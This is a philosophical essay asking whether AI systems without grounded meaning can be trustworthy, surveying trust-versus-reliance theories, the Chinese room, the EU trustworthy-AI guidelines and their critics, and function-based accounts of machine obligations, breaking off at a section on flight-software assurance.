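# Can a System Without Grounded Meaning Be Trustworthy?

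## What trustworthiness and grounded meaning are

Trustworthiness is the property that makes it appropriate to trust a person or thing. Governments, companies and ordinary users now ask for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI), especially trustworthy language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many philosophers hold that these programs attach no meaning of their own to the words they produce. If these philosophers are right, it is not obvious that it makes sense to ask for trustworthy language models.

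In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) briefly discussed whether a system must understand language before we can trust its use of language. (Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks; language models are the best-known kind.) One might argue that it must, they wrote, but people already trust factory machines to make auto parts without asking what the machines understand. They suggested that language is perhaps special because only humans have it. They also noted that understanding is not enough for trust, since people who understand a language use it to deceive. That leaves the proposal that understanding might be a necessary condition of trust for language, and perhaps only for language.

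In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) argue that how far we can trust machines to drive cars, diagnose diseases or care for the elderly depends on how much, and in what way, the machines understand our world. This claim is broader than the Stanford one, since driving is not a use of language, and it is harder to reconcile with the auto parts example.

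Whether trustworthiness requires understanding and whether present systems lack understanding are separate questions. Someone can think that trustworthy speech requires understanding and that chatbots have it, or that chatbots understand nothing and that this matters no more than it does for a factory machine. Both questions stay vague until their terms are clear, and "trust" needs the most clarification.

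### Reliance and trust

To rely on a person or thing is to act on the expectation that it will do something. Suppose you go away for two weeks and need the plants on your balcony watered. You could fit a timer to the tap, or you could ask your neighbour, who says she will come every other day. Either way, you are relying on something that may not happen. If the timer's battery died and you came home to dead plants, you would be disappointed. If the neighbour had never come, you would also blame her.

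Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance by how failure affects us. We can be disappointed when someone we only relied on fails us, but we are let down or betrayed only if we trusted them. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only relied on him. We can therefore merely rely on people as well as machines, and sometimes we have little choice. Baier gives the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. We may go on buying there and count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, though we no longer trust.

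Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance plus something else, and they disagree about what else it requires. Baier's answer is goodwill. On this account, you trust the neighbour if you count on her wishing you well, rather than on her habits or her fear of a quarrel. You accept that she could harm what you care about, but you do not expect her to. You also leave her some discretion. She may decide to come daily in a hot week, but if she repots everything, she has exceeded that discretion, even if she meant well. Baier's essay gives the similar example of a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple.

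In early work summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Karen Jones added the requirement that the neighbour be favourably moved by the thought that you are counting on her, since a benevolent person may not want you to count on her. One objection to the goodwill view is that we trust strangers without supposing that they feel anything for us. Another is that once its defenders stretch "goodwill" to cover conscientiousness and every other decent motive, the word hardly means anything, which is why Jones later gave the theory up.

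Katherine Hawley explains trustworthiness in terms of commitment rather than motive, as Baier had. The neighbour committed herself to coming when she said she would, and to be trustworthy in this respect she need only keep that commitment, whether out of kindness or because she likes sitting on your balcony. Suppose instead that she never promised anything, but that her own hose has always sprayed over the railing and kept your plants alive. You could rely on that, but you could hardly feel betrayed if she replaced the hose and the spray stopped. Hawley's own example of reliance without commitment, which *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, is a colleague who habitually brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers.

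Her account explains distrust well, since we can distrust a careless person without suspecting ill will. An example from Andrew Kirton is harder for it to explain. An enlisted sailor struggling in the water trusts his rescuers to ignore their commitment to save the officers first, and feels betrayed when they honour it.

On the rational-choice view, which Jones calls the risk-assessment view, reliance needs nothing added to count as trust. You trust the neighbour when you judge the risk of relying on her to be low, and her reasons matter to you only as evidence of whether she will turn up. If she comes because she fears your temper, she is as trustworthy as a friend who comes gladly. Russell Hardin asked for slightly more, that she treat your interests as part of her own because she wants to keep the relationship going, perhaps because she will need someone to feed her cat in August. Jones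 objected that such views leave no difference between trust and mere reliance. This is clear on the balcony, where the neighbour and the timer would differ only in how likely they are to do the job. "Trustworthy" then means only "reliable", which may appeal to someone who wants to call machines trustworthy but reduces a demand for trustworthy AI to a demand for AI that works.

Jones held that her old car was reliable but not trustworthy, because one can trust only things that have wills. She did not limit trust to humans, writing that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, went further and defended trust in ordinary devices. It makes no sense to be angry with a coin for landing tails when you bet on heads, but it makes some sense to be annoyed when a vending machine fails to register the same coin, because working in vending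 machines is part of what coins are for. People believe they are entitled to have a device work, which goes beyond judging that it probably will.

Nickel also rejected the view that trust in a car is really trust in its makers. When you turn the key, you rely on the ignition to fire, which no Honda employee does for you. He aimed to show that people trust artefacts, not that this trust is legitimate in the deepest sense. The feelings he appealed to are frustration and anger, not betrayal. We may call this attitude object trust, and it consists largely of reliance. In interpersonal trust, the kind you place in the neighbour, you expect sincerity, goodwill or kept commitments.

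Both kinds of trust are attitudes, whereas trustworthiness is a property, and each can occur without the other. People sometimes trust swindlers and distrust honest strangers. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) summarize decades of argument about trustworthiness by defining it as reliability plus some further factor, X. Philosophers have never agreed on what X is.

### Meaning of a system's own

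Grounded meaning is meaning that a system's symbols or internal states have through their own connection to the world, and not only through our interpretation. A note you leave for a neighbour, such as "fern: twice a week", lacks grounded meaning because it means something only because you both read English. The best-known argument that computer programs also lack grounded meaning is the Chinese room.

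In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) disputed enthusiasts' claim that a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the short stories it answered questions about. In a typical story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, though the story doesn't say so. Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a closed room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out when certain others come in. The rules identify characters only by shape. Unknown to him, the characters that come in form stories and questions, and those he sends out form answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He has carried out every step of the program, and Searle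 wrote that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*). He therefore argued that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

Some of Searle's critics answered that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper does understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the characters stand for hamburgers. This reply is less decisive than Searle thought, because he assumed that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside the man does either. A defender of the critics' answer will deny that assumption.

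Searle stipulates that the room's answers are good, which is the important fact about it for trust. A person outside who acts on those answers will do as well as if she had asked a native speaker, so any reason she has not to trust the room must be something other than its record.

Stevan Harnad located the gap more narrowly in 1990, with what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn a language from nothing but a dictionary written in that language would go in circles from word to word, without ever reaching the things the words stand for. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes any system that has only symbols as being in the same position.

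The robot reply to Searle proposes that a camera and a pair of legs could give the system's symbols meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his answer. Even if the room is inside the robot, with some of the incoming characters coming from the camera and some of the outgoing ones driving the motors, the man inside still only follows rules for shapes. The two problems differ on whether a camera could help. It is at least the right sort of addition if symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to things, but it only supplies more input if running a program is never enough.

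A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections with numerical weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large collection of websites, books, articles and code. At each position, the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should get the highest probability. The usual design, the transformer, uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from other tokens in the passage, so that a noun in one clause can affect how the network processes "it" in another. To produce text, the program computes the probabilities,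 picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on sample replies and on human rankings of replies. They also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this that a model only predicts tokens, because the training objective explains how the weights came about but does not fully describe what the finished network does.

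Whether such a network is in the dictionary reader's position is fiercely disputed, but what would settle the question is somewhat clearer. Millière and Buckner report that theories that try to explain meaning in natural terms have converged on two requirements for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, in that things of that kind reliably cause it. The system must also use that information, so that altering the state would alter the system's behaviour in an intelligible way. These requirements do not yet explain how a state can be mistaken. If flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too, a purely causal theory implies that the state correctly represents "fly or bee", even when a bee triggers it. Theorists therefore appeal to function. Evolution selected the state for detecting flies, so the state is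 mistaken when a bee triggers it. In a neural network, training may do the selecting.

Meaning in this sense differs from reference, understanding and belief, though the debate uses all four words as if they were interchangeable. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. Saul Kripke argued that speakers can refer to things about which they know very little or have false beliefs. You can refer to the aspidistra when you ask a neighbour to look after it, even if you don't know which pot it is in. Words such as "justice" have a meaning but no clear object to refer to. Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. A person who understands plants, for example, can work out that the one in the small clay pot will dry out first. To believe something is to take it to be true, and we often understand things we don't believe, such as a lie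 we have seen through.

Bommasani and colleagues set out three accounts of what it is to understand a language. Internalists say it is retrieving the right internal representations in response to words. Referentialists say it is being in a position to know what would make a sentence true. Pragmatists say it requires only a disposition to use language in the right way, whatever happens inside the system. The choice between them matters for the Stanford proposal. If pragmatists are right, even full understanding would imply nothing about whether we can trust a system, because it guarantees nothing about the system's internal structure or its relation to the non-linguistic world. If internalists are right, understanding involves internal structures that engineers might examine and perhaps use to predict and control the system. Anyone who makes understanding a condition of trust therefore needs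 an account of understanding that shows how it could support trust.

### Four conditions

People who want a language-producing system to be trustworthy may want any of four things. The simplest is reliability, the first term in Dorsch and Deroy's sum. Nickel cites an engineering definition of reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated period. A timer may therefore be very reliable for one summer and useless after a frost. Dorsch and Deroy add that success must extend to relevant situations that did not arise, but neither definition mentions meaning. They describe a risk-scoring tool in child welfare work that its users thought unreliable because the score seemed to change at random when they reran it on what looked like the same inputs.

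Truthfulness requires statements that can be true or false. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes trusting a speaker's word as being optimistic at least that she is telling the truth or, more strongly, that she knows what she says. A speaker can fall short by being sincere but mistaken, or by trying to deceive but accidentally saying something true. Accuracy requires only that the words mean something to the people who check them. Sincerity requires a speaker with beliefs, so a system without beliefs could be accurate but could not be honest or lie.

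To be accountable is to be open to demands for an explanation and to the consequences of failure. If the plants die, you can ask the neighbour what happened, and she may owe you an apology or a replacement. Dorsch and Deroy cite a different definition, on which moral accountability is the capacity to change behaviour so as to correct wrongdoing. A machine might meet that definition by retraining, without ever having to answer to anyone. Bommasani and colleagues say that how one thinks of responsibility and agency determines whether a system must understand language before we can hold it accountable for what it produces. The right party to hold accountable may also be a person or a firm rather than the system.

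The last condition is reasoning that rests on meaning. The timer opens the valve at six whether or not it has rained. The neighbour feels the soil, finds it wet and goes home, and her conclusion depends on what water and roots are. Dorsch and Deroy similarly say that when we trust, we expect the right action for the right reasons, as when a data scientist makes sure that a sample is representative because this avoids bias. Correct reasoning does not always depend on meaning. From "if A then B" and "A" we may infer "B" whatever the letters stand for, and a device that knows nothing about A can draw the inference without error. Philosophers disagree about how much more than this genuine reasoning involves. Millière and Buckner report Paul Boghossian's view that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. Others regard this as too intellectually demanding, since it would exclude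 much of what animals do and what people do unconsciously.

### Three ways a demand can go wrong

People who call the demand for trustworthy AI nonsense, as some philosophers do, may have different complaints in mind. A demand is a category mistake if it asks for a property that the kind of thing in question can neither have nor fail to have. Requiring a watering timer to be sincere is a category mistake, because a timer can be neither sincere nor insincere. Other demands make sense but are impossible to meet, such as the demand for a timer that works forever in all conditions. Still others can be met but haven't been yet, such as the demand for a timer with a rain sensor when the shop has none. We should withdraw or reword a demand of the first kind, lower one of the second, and keep working to meet one of the third.

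Writers slide between these complaints. Dorsch and Deroy argue that automated systems cannot be morally trustworthy because such systems do not act from a recognition of right and wrong. But they say that this will hold "until such time as they can be designed to exhibit moral rationality", which suggests that the demand is merely unmet. Searle also shifts. He says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing because "they are not in that line of business", which suggests that it is a category mistake to expect understanding from them. Shortly afterwards he puts the computer's understanding at zero, which seems to treat the demand as one that applies to the computer and that it fails to meet. His considered view differs from both. He holds that no program can meet the demand merely by being a program, though a machine with the causal powers of a brain could.

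## The European guidelines for trustworthy AI and the charge of nonsense

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. This High-Level Expert Group circulated draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) became the best-known demand for trustworthy AI. According to the group, trustworthy AI is lawful, respects ethical principles and values, and is robust, both technically and in its social setting.

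The group then set seven requirements that a trustworthy system should meet. People must keep control of it and be able to make informed decisions (human agency and oversight). It must be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan (technical robustness and safety). It must protect personal data and control access to them (privacy and data governance). Its decisions must be traceable, those responsible must explain them in terms that suit the listener, and people must know when they are dealing with a machine (transparency). It must avoid unfair bias and be accessible to disabled people (diversity, non-discrimination and fairness). It should benefit everyone, including future generations, without damaging the environment (societal and environmental well-being). Someone must be responsible for the outcomes, auditors must be able to examine the algorithms and data, and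 people harmed by the system must have a means of redress (accountability). In July 2020, after a trial with volunteers, the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems.

This list includes reliability and accountability. It covers truthfulness only as accuracy, and none of its requirements concern what a system understands or whether its words mean anything to it.

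The group did not make clear why these seven requirements belong together or what we are supposed to trust. On the first point, Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that such lists give no underlying reason for including a property, and so no way to deal with systems their compilers did not have in mind. They add that a list may describe AI that is merely reliable, since the compilers hardly ever mention the distinction between trust and reliance. On the second point, the group conceded that trust is "usually not a property ascribed to machines", in a passage shown on a slide by KCESP (2023), a British centre for public discussion of science and ethics. In the same passage, the group asked for trust in the people and processes around AI systems as well as in the systems themselves. Either may be trustworthy without the other, as when a careful hospital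 owns a bad scanner.

The phrase nevertheless passed from advice into law. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act drew on the guidelines. The Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, includes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI in its purpose, and its preamble includes the group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. The Act does not define "trustworthy", and its binding duties depend on how risky a system or use is, so the word states an aim rather than a legal test.

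### Metzinger's objection and Ryan's argument

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts, objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI" as soon as the guidelines came out. In a newspaper article, reprinted in long extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that the guidelines were a compromise he was not proud of, though they were the best in the world on their subject. He called the idea behind them "conceptual nonsense" because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". He added that good, robust AI would only make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. He concluded that talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, with debates on ethics as decoration.

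Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, observes that the complaint about markets is independent of the complaint about the concept. A company can use a clear concept just for show. The example of the untrustworthy government shows that a good tool does not make its owner good, not that the concept is confused. The conceptual complaint rests on the premise that only humans can be trustworthy, and Metzinger needs an argument for that premise.

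Mark Ryan gave the fullest one in 2020. According to Freiman's summary, Ryan sorted philosophical accounts of trust into three groups and asked whether an AI system could satisfy any of them.

Affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's, require the trusted party to act from goodwill, which an AI system cannot do. On normative accounts, you both predict that a person will do something and think she ought to do it, and she must be capable of taking moral responsibility for it. Ryan held that AI systems lack this capacity too. An AI system could satisfy a rational account, on which you merely calculate whether to count on it, but Ryan argued that this "should not be called trust at all", since a one-sided prediction is only a form of reliance. He concluded that trust cannot be directed at AI and urged people who work on AI ethics to replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

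The reach of this argument depends on two of its steps. One, about rational accounts, will convince only those who already think that trust is more than reliance. Someone who holds the risk-assessment view can accept everything Ryan says about goodwill and responsibility and still call a well-tested system trustworthy, in what they consider the only sense of the word.

The other step goes from what AI lacks to the charge that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense. But lacking goodwill does not make it senseless to ask for goodwill. A swindler lacks it too, and he is simply untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues state the critics' claim more exactly, as the claim that calling AI systems either trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like ascribing colours to numbers. To defend it, the critics must say that present systems have no will at all, good or bad, and no obligations that they could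 break. This is plausible, but it covers only present systems. Margit Sutrop, who also wants us to speak of reliance on AI, allows that we could trust an AI that was sufficiently like a human being. If she is right, the demand for a trustworthy machine is unmet but not nonsensical, and Ryan's argument does not support Metzinger's claim that "only humans" can be trustworthy.

### Irresponsible or incoherent

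Someone who rejects Ryan's conclusion might look for a kind of trust that suits machines. Two definitions are candidates because neither requires a machine to wish anyone well. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about her rope and attends to the rock. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, whose account Zanotti and colleagues report, say that a physician trusts a medical AI when she is willing to rely on it without gathering further information about what it can do. She starts by relying on it and watching the results, and at some point she stops watching.

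But if this is trust, it may be bad to encourage it. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* criticizes the guidelines' emphasis on transparency because people who trust something feel little need to inspect it. Human oversight, the first of the seven requirements, fits even less well with an attitude of not checking. The demand for trustworthy AI then seems either irresponsible, because it encourages people to stop checking systems that need checking, or incoherent, because it requires machines to have motives that they cannot have.

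The charge of irresponsibility confuses the attitude of trust with the property of trustworthiness. Engineers can try to build a lift so safe that passengers need not think about it, while inspectors still examine it every year. A regulator can likewise ask for AI that would deserve unquestioning use without asking anyone to use it that way before it does. The charge does highlight how hard it is for a neural network to deserve such use. In a well-known experiment, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with about 99 per cent confidence. A classifier with an excellent average record can still make errors of this kind, which nobody who knew only the record would expect. Such errors are a good reason to keep checking, and they make trustworthiness difficult to achieve and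 verify, but it still makes sense to ask for it. The charge of incoherence repeats Ryan's argument and has the same limits.

### Asking only for reliability

Dorsch and Deroy agree with the critics that machines cannot be morally trustworthy, but argue that nobody needs them to be. Their main case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the child welfare tool whose scores seemed to its users to change at random. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, the tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score of up to 20, which predicts how likely child welfare services are to be involved in the long term. Above a certain threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a human screener decides, with the score as one consideration. The screener has information that the tool lacks, for instance that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other. She needs a way to tell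 whether to follow the score in a given case.

Dorsch and Deroy ask whether a morally trustworthy tool would help the screener. Suppose a morally perfect person took over the tool's job. That person would act for the right reasons, but the screener would still not know whether today's score was correct, because knowing right from wrong does not tell anyone which facts predict neglect. Suppose instead that the tool had emotions and could report that fear led it to give a score of 15 out of 20. The screener would then have to find out what the fear was about. An explanation of the score would be useful to her, but a program can produce one without being motivated by the reasons it lists.

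They conclude that the tool should give a second number showing how reliable the first one is. A score of 18 with 80 per cent confidence calls for a different response from a score of 18 with 20 per cent confidence. They cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which such numbers helped people adjust how much they relied on an AI system. Ideally the tool would also show what would have changed its assessment, for example that its confidence would have dropped to 20 per cent without a parent's recent drug charge. For public communication, they propose that anyone who can replace "trustworthy" with "reliable" without losing meaning should do so.

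For the number the tool gives, Dorsch and Deroy recommend the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged, TP/(TP + FP), where TP stands for true positives and FP for false positives. Recall is the share of cases needing a flag that got one, TP/(TP + FN), where FN stands for false negatives. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). Suppose the tool flags 50 calls, 40 of them rightly, and misses ten others that it should have flagged. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.8. But the F1 score describes the whole batch and is the same for correct and mistaken flags, so it cannot help the screener decide which flags to doubt.

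She needs an estimate for each case to do that. Dorsch and Deroy also mention methods that provide one, including logistic regression, which the Allegheny tool uses. Such estimates would serve their purpose if they were well calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the predictions the tool made with 80 per cent confidence turned out to be right. The proposal is still defensible if it uses these estimates instead of the number they chiefly recommend.

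A more serious limit is that Dorsch and Deroy confine their argument to systems trained on data with a ground truth, a known right answer to compare the output against. Even the child welfare tool fits this description imperfectly. Its known answer is whether child welfare services later became involved, which depends partly on what screeners decide and is not the same as whether a child came to harm. For much of what a chatbot writes, such as advice on a quarrel with a sister, there is no known right answer.

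Dorsch and Deroy give the example of letting your partner cut your hair, though she has never cut anyone's. She has no record of reliability, but you know that she will be careful because she cares how you would feel if she weren't. Your trust in her takes the place of a record. Dorsch and Deroy say that trust need not play this role with the systems they have in mind, and that it would be bad engineering to use those systems on tasks they weren't trained for. But people give language models unfamiliar tasks every day, and in those cases users can rely on neither a record of reliability nor the kind of care a partner has.

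### Keeping the word

Freiman thinks that the campaign against the phrase "trustworthy AI" raises a serious concern but will not succeed. If we treat a system as the kind of thing that can bear responsibility, the people who design, sell and maintain it may escape scrutiny. But too many legislators, engineers and investors already use the phrase, and Freiman regards correcting them as a waste of limited resources. In Freiman's view, scholars of trust would do better to study who holds power over AI, and which communities distrust it and why. This argument predicts that the phrase will stay in use but does not defend it, since people can keep using a confused term for a long time.

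Others defend the usage. Braun, Bleher and Hummel, whom Freiman cites, point out that people trust guide dogs, institutions and prostheses. All three examples count against the claim that we can trust only humans, though not equally. Someone who thinks trust requires goodwill or commitment could accept the first two, because a dog may be attached to its owner and an institution can make promises through its officers. The prosthesis is the example that resembles software, but a critic will answer that the wearer only relies on it. Nickel's defence of trust in devices, specifically object trust, bears on this point.

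Zanotti and colleagues start by asking what the notion of trustworthy AI is for, rather than by choosing a theory of trust and seeing whether it fits AI. Technical robustness is only one of the seven requirements in the guidelines, so they think the notion is meant to cover more than performance. Their example is software that detects skin cancer in images. In tests, such programs do as well as doctors and often better. Yet some have done significantly worse on dark skin, and when a program gets a diagnosis wrong, it is usually impossible to reconstruct why. Patients therefore have reason to want a program that is also fair, as transparent as possible and subject to human oversight.

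They therefore distinguish trust between people from trust between people and AI systems, but argue that the two share a core. Both require reliability and something further that gives some assurance to a person at risk. When your colleague Jessie holds a rickety ladder for you, you cannot be certain that Jessie will pay attention, but Jessie has a moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose. With an AI system, the assurance comes from the values and constraints that people have built into the system and how they use it. The charge of nonsense then fails, because it assumes that trust in AI must work like trust in people.

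I would be too quick to say that this merely changes the subject, but the shared core is thinner than it looks.

 

Jessie's obligation reassures you because Jessie can recognise it and act on it, whereas a program does not recognise a fairness constraint. The constraint reassures you only if the developers chose it well and somebody checks that it works, so the assurance is about those people or about another aspect of the program's performance. For instance, a program that gives poor results on dark skin is simply unreliable for patients with dark skin, and an engineer who stated the conditions of use properly would say so.

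Not every requirement on the list reduces to reliability in this way. A program could diagnose all patients equally well and still pass their records to an insurer. Zanotti and colleagues are right that reliability at the assigned task leaves out things the guidelines demand, but it is less clear whether "trust" is the right name for those things. They reject a broader notion of reliability partly because trust, unlike reliance, is linked to risk and vulnerability. Yet one of their own examples of ordinary reliance is a seat belt, and people who rely on seat belts are also vulnerable.

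### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp are more ambitious, offering a single account of trustworthiness for people and machines. They define it as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. The stronger someone's disposition to fulfil a particular obligation, the more trustworthy they are in that respect. Calling someone trustworthy without qualification means that they come close enough to maximal trustworthiness by the standards of the context. The context also determines which obligations matter, such as feeding the children for a babysitter or diagnosing illness for a physician. The difficulty is explaining how a machine could have obligations.

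Simion and Kelp argue that bad design is a problem for Hawley's account of trustworthiness as keeping commitments. The account looks promising because it requires no particular motive. A program that diagnoses cancer has promised nothing, but perhaps its design commits it to identifying tumours. If a design flaw leaves the program unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours, however, it still does everything its design specifies. It therefore keeps all its commitments and counts as no less trustworthy than a program that finds those tumours. The same would be true if the design included a line that made the program crash whenever a common tumour appeared.

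Hawley has an answer to this kind of problem for people. Someone who takes on a role must also take on further commitments, so a doctor cannot excuse herself by saying that she never promised to look for common tumours. Simion and Kelp argue that this answer does not extend to cancer-diagnosis programs. One might say that any such program ought to be designed to look for common tumours because of the kind of program it is. But only particular programs and models have designs, they object, and the general kind has none, so the further commitment has no source. They also find it odd that, on Hawley's view, one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments altogether. On that view, a self-driving car that refused every destination would be trustworthy.

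Simion and Kelp's own answer is that obligations come from functions, and artefacts can have two kinds. A design function comes from the designer's intentions, and an invention can have one without ever having worked. An etiological function comes from a history of success, in which things of a certain kind did something beneficial and this helps to explain why that kind still exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because our ancestors' hearts kept them alive by doing so. A knife has the function of cutting in both senses. Each function sets a norm for how the thing ought to work, and a thing that violates the norm is malfunctioning. When the two norms conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological norm takes priority, because what matters most about a thing with a function is that it fulfils that function reliably.

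The badly designed program works just as its designers planned. But cancer-diagnosis programs exist today partly because programs of that kind have recognised tumours, so this one too ought to recognise the common ones, whatever its design specifies. It doesn't, and is therefore less trustworthy than a program that does. The account also gives the policy lists the rationale they lacked, since a property belongs on the list for a given system if the system needs it to fulfil its obligations. A program that scores creditworthiness ought to be explainable, because people whom a bank has refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic program may owe patients less explanation, on the ground that lay people would understand little of it. (The doctor who must decide whether to operate is in a different position.)

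A history of success takes time to build, however. The first program of a new kind has only its design functions, so if its designers left out something essential, the problem of bad design returns. We could assign the program to an older and broader kind, such as diagnostic instruments in general, but then its obligations would depend on how broadly we define that kind.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises a different objection, about which functions count. He does not dispute that a machine can have obligations in the limited sense in which a heart ought to pump blood. The cancer program has a function of representing, because developers train it to classify images accurately and its accuracy explains why people keep using it. The same is true of FaceNet, which identifies faces. But Carter argues that most AI systems do not have this kind of function. Developers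 optimised AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program, to write useful code, ChatGPT to converse fluently, and YouTube's recommender to keep people watching, and as a result the recommender has promoted conspiracy videos.

If every function acquired through success generates the relevant obligations, then a recommender that is as good as possible at keeping people watching is maximally trustworthy. Carter considers this plainly unacceptable. If only representational functions generate them, the recommender rightly no longer counts as trustworthy, but neither does AlphaCode or most of the AI that people are building. The account then could not distinguish a useful programming tool from a source of conspiracy theories.

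Simion and Kelp's account is more flexible than Carter allows. He infers a system's function from the measure its developers optimised, but on their account the function depends on the benefit that explains why the system still exists, and the two can differ. Carter notes that people often use ChatGPT to find things out. If its answers were fluent but always false, many of them would presumably stop using it, so a chatbot might acquire a function of informing people even if its developers first aimed at fluency.

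Simion and Kelp could also count only successes that benefit the person who relies on the system, though they do not make this a condition. AlphaCode's working programs benefit the programmer, while longer viewing benefits YouTube's advertising business and may do nothing for the viewer. This would separate the two cases without mentioning representation, and it suits the examples of the heart and the knife. But someone would have to judge independently what was good for people, because that cannot be determined just from a history of what they went on using.

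The choice also affects whether trustworthiness depends on meaning. Some theories explain representation by function, as in the case of the frog and the bee. On these theories, a program that has acquired the function of representing tumours is at least a candidate for having states that are about tumours. If only functions of representing counted, trustworthy AI would be limited to systems with some claim to grounded meaning. But if other kinds of function count too, a program could be trustworthy at writing code even if nothing in it represents anything.

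### What the charge rules out

The charge of nonsense is a weak objection to the word "trustworthy", and Metzinger himself has not held to it strictly. A year after the guidelines came out, Coeckelbergh and Metzinger (2020), in *Warum das EU-Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz enttäuscht*, a Tagesspiegel article otherwise critical of the Commission's plans, praised the Commission for adhering to the ideal of trustworthiness. In an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right and described the hope that ethically trustworthy technology would give Europe an advantage over the United States and China. He may have been thinking of the people behind the technology, but he called the technology itself trustworthy. Computer science already has a similar use of the word. According to Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues,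 in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, computer scientists often treat trust as a set of system properties that they can formalise and evaluate.

The charge also doesn't show that the word "trustworthy" names no property. A cancer-detection program either has or lacks the disposition to do what programs of its kind ought to do, and one that misses common tumours lacks it, so the demand for trustworthy AI is intelligible. Legislators might still do better to ask for systems that are reliable, fair, secure and open to inspection, because "trustworthy" encourages people to expect from a machine what they expect from a neighbour. The word may also distract them from the people who ought to answer for the machine, which is why Joanna Bryson, another critic Freiman discusses, wants us to speak of trust only in connection with humans.

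The charge of nonsense is strongest against interpersonal trust. If present systems have no goodwill and cannot take responsibility, it is a mistake to feel betrayed by one, however well it has performed. But Ryan reaches this conclusion without any premise about meaning. A system might understand every word it produced and still not care what happened to you. Understanding matters only as a precondition, because nobody can be moved by the thought that you are counting on them unless they can have that thought. Ryan's argument sets no such precondition for object trust, and it leaves open whether a system must understand what it tells us before we can rely on it, even if we can rely on its steering or its scores without such understanding.

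## Flight software: how engineers assess a system that understands nothing

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The software also protects against some pilot errors, for instance by stopping the nose from rising further when the aircraft is close to a stall. The program has no concept of a stall. It receives a number for the angle at which the air meets the wing, compares it with another number and sends out a third. Passengers' lives depend on the result, and engineers have to show that relying on it is reasonable.

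Engineers assess flight software through assurance, the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system. They first state the intended function, such as keeping the angle below a limit, then work out how its failure would affect the aircraft. Aviation regulators grade failures by severity, from minor ones that slightly add to the crew's workload to catastrophic ones that could destroy the aircraft. The more severe the failure, the lower the rate they tolerate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known requirement for civil airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The engineers then need evidence that the system meets the requirement.

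If a system had exactly one such failure per billion hours on average, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about one chance in ten of a failure over 30 years, and every aircraft has many critical systems. The American guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite left software faults out of the figure. They object that regulators who put numbers on the other risks have no good reason to exempt software.

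### Three billion hours

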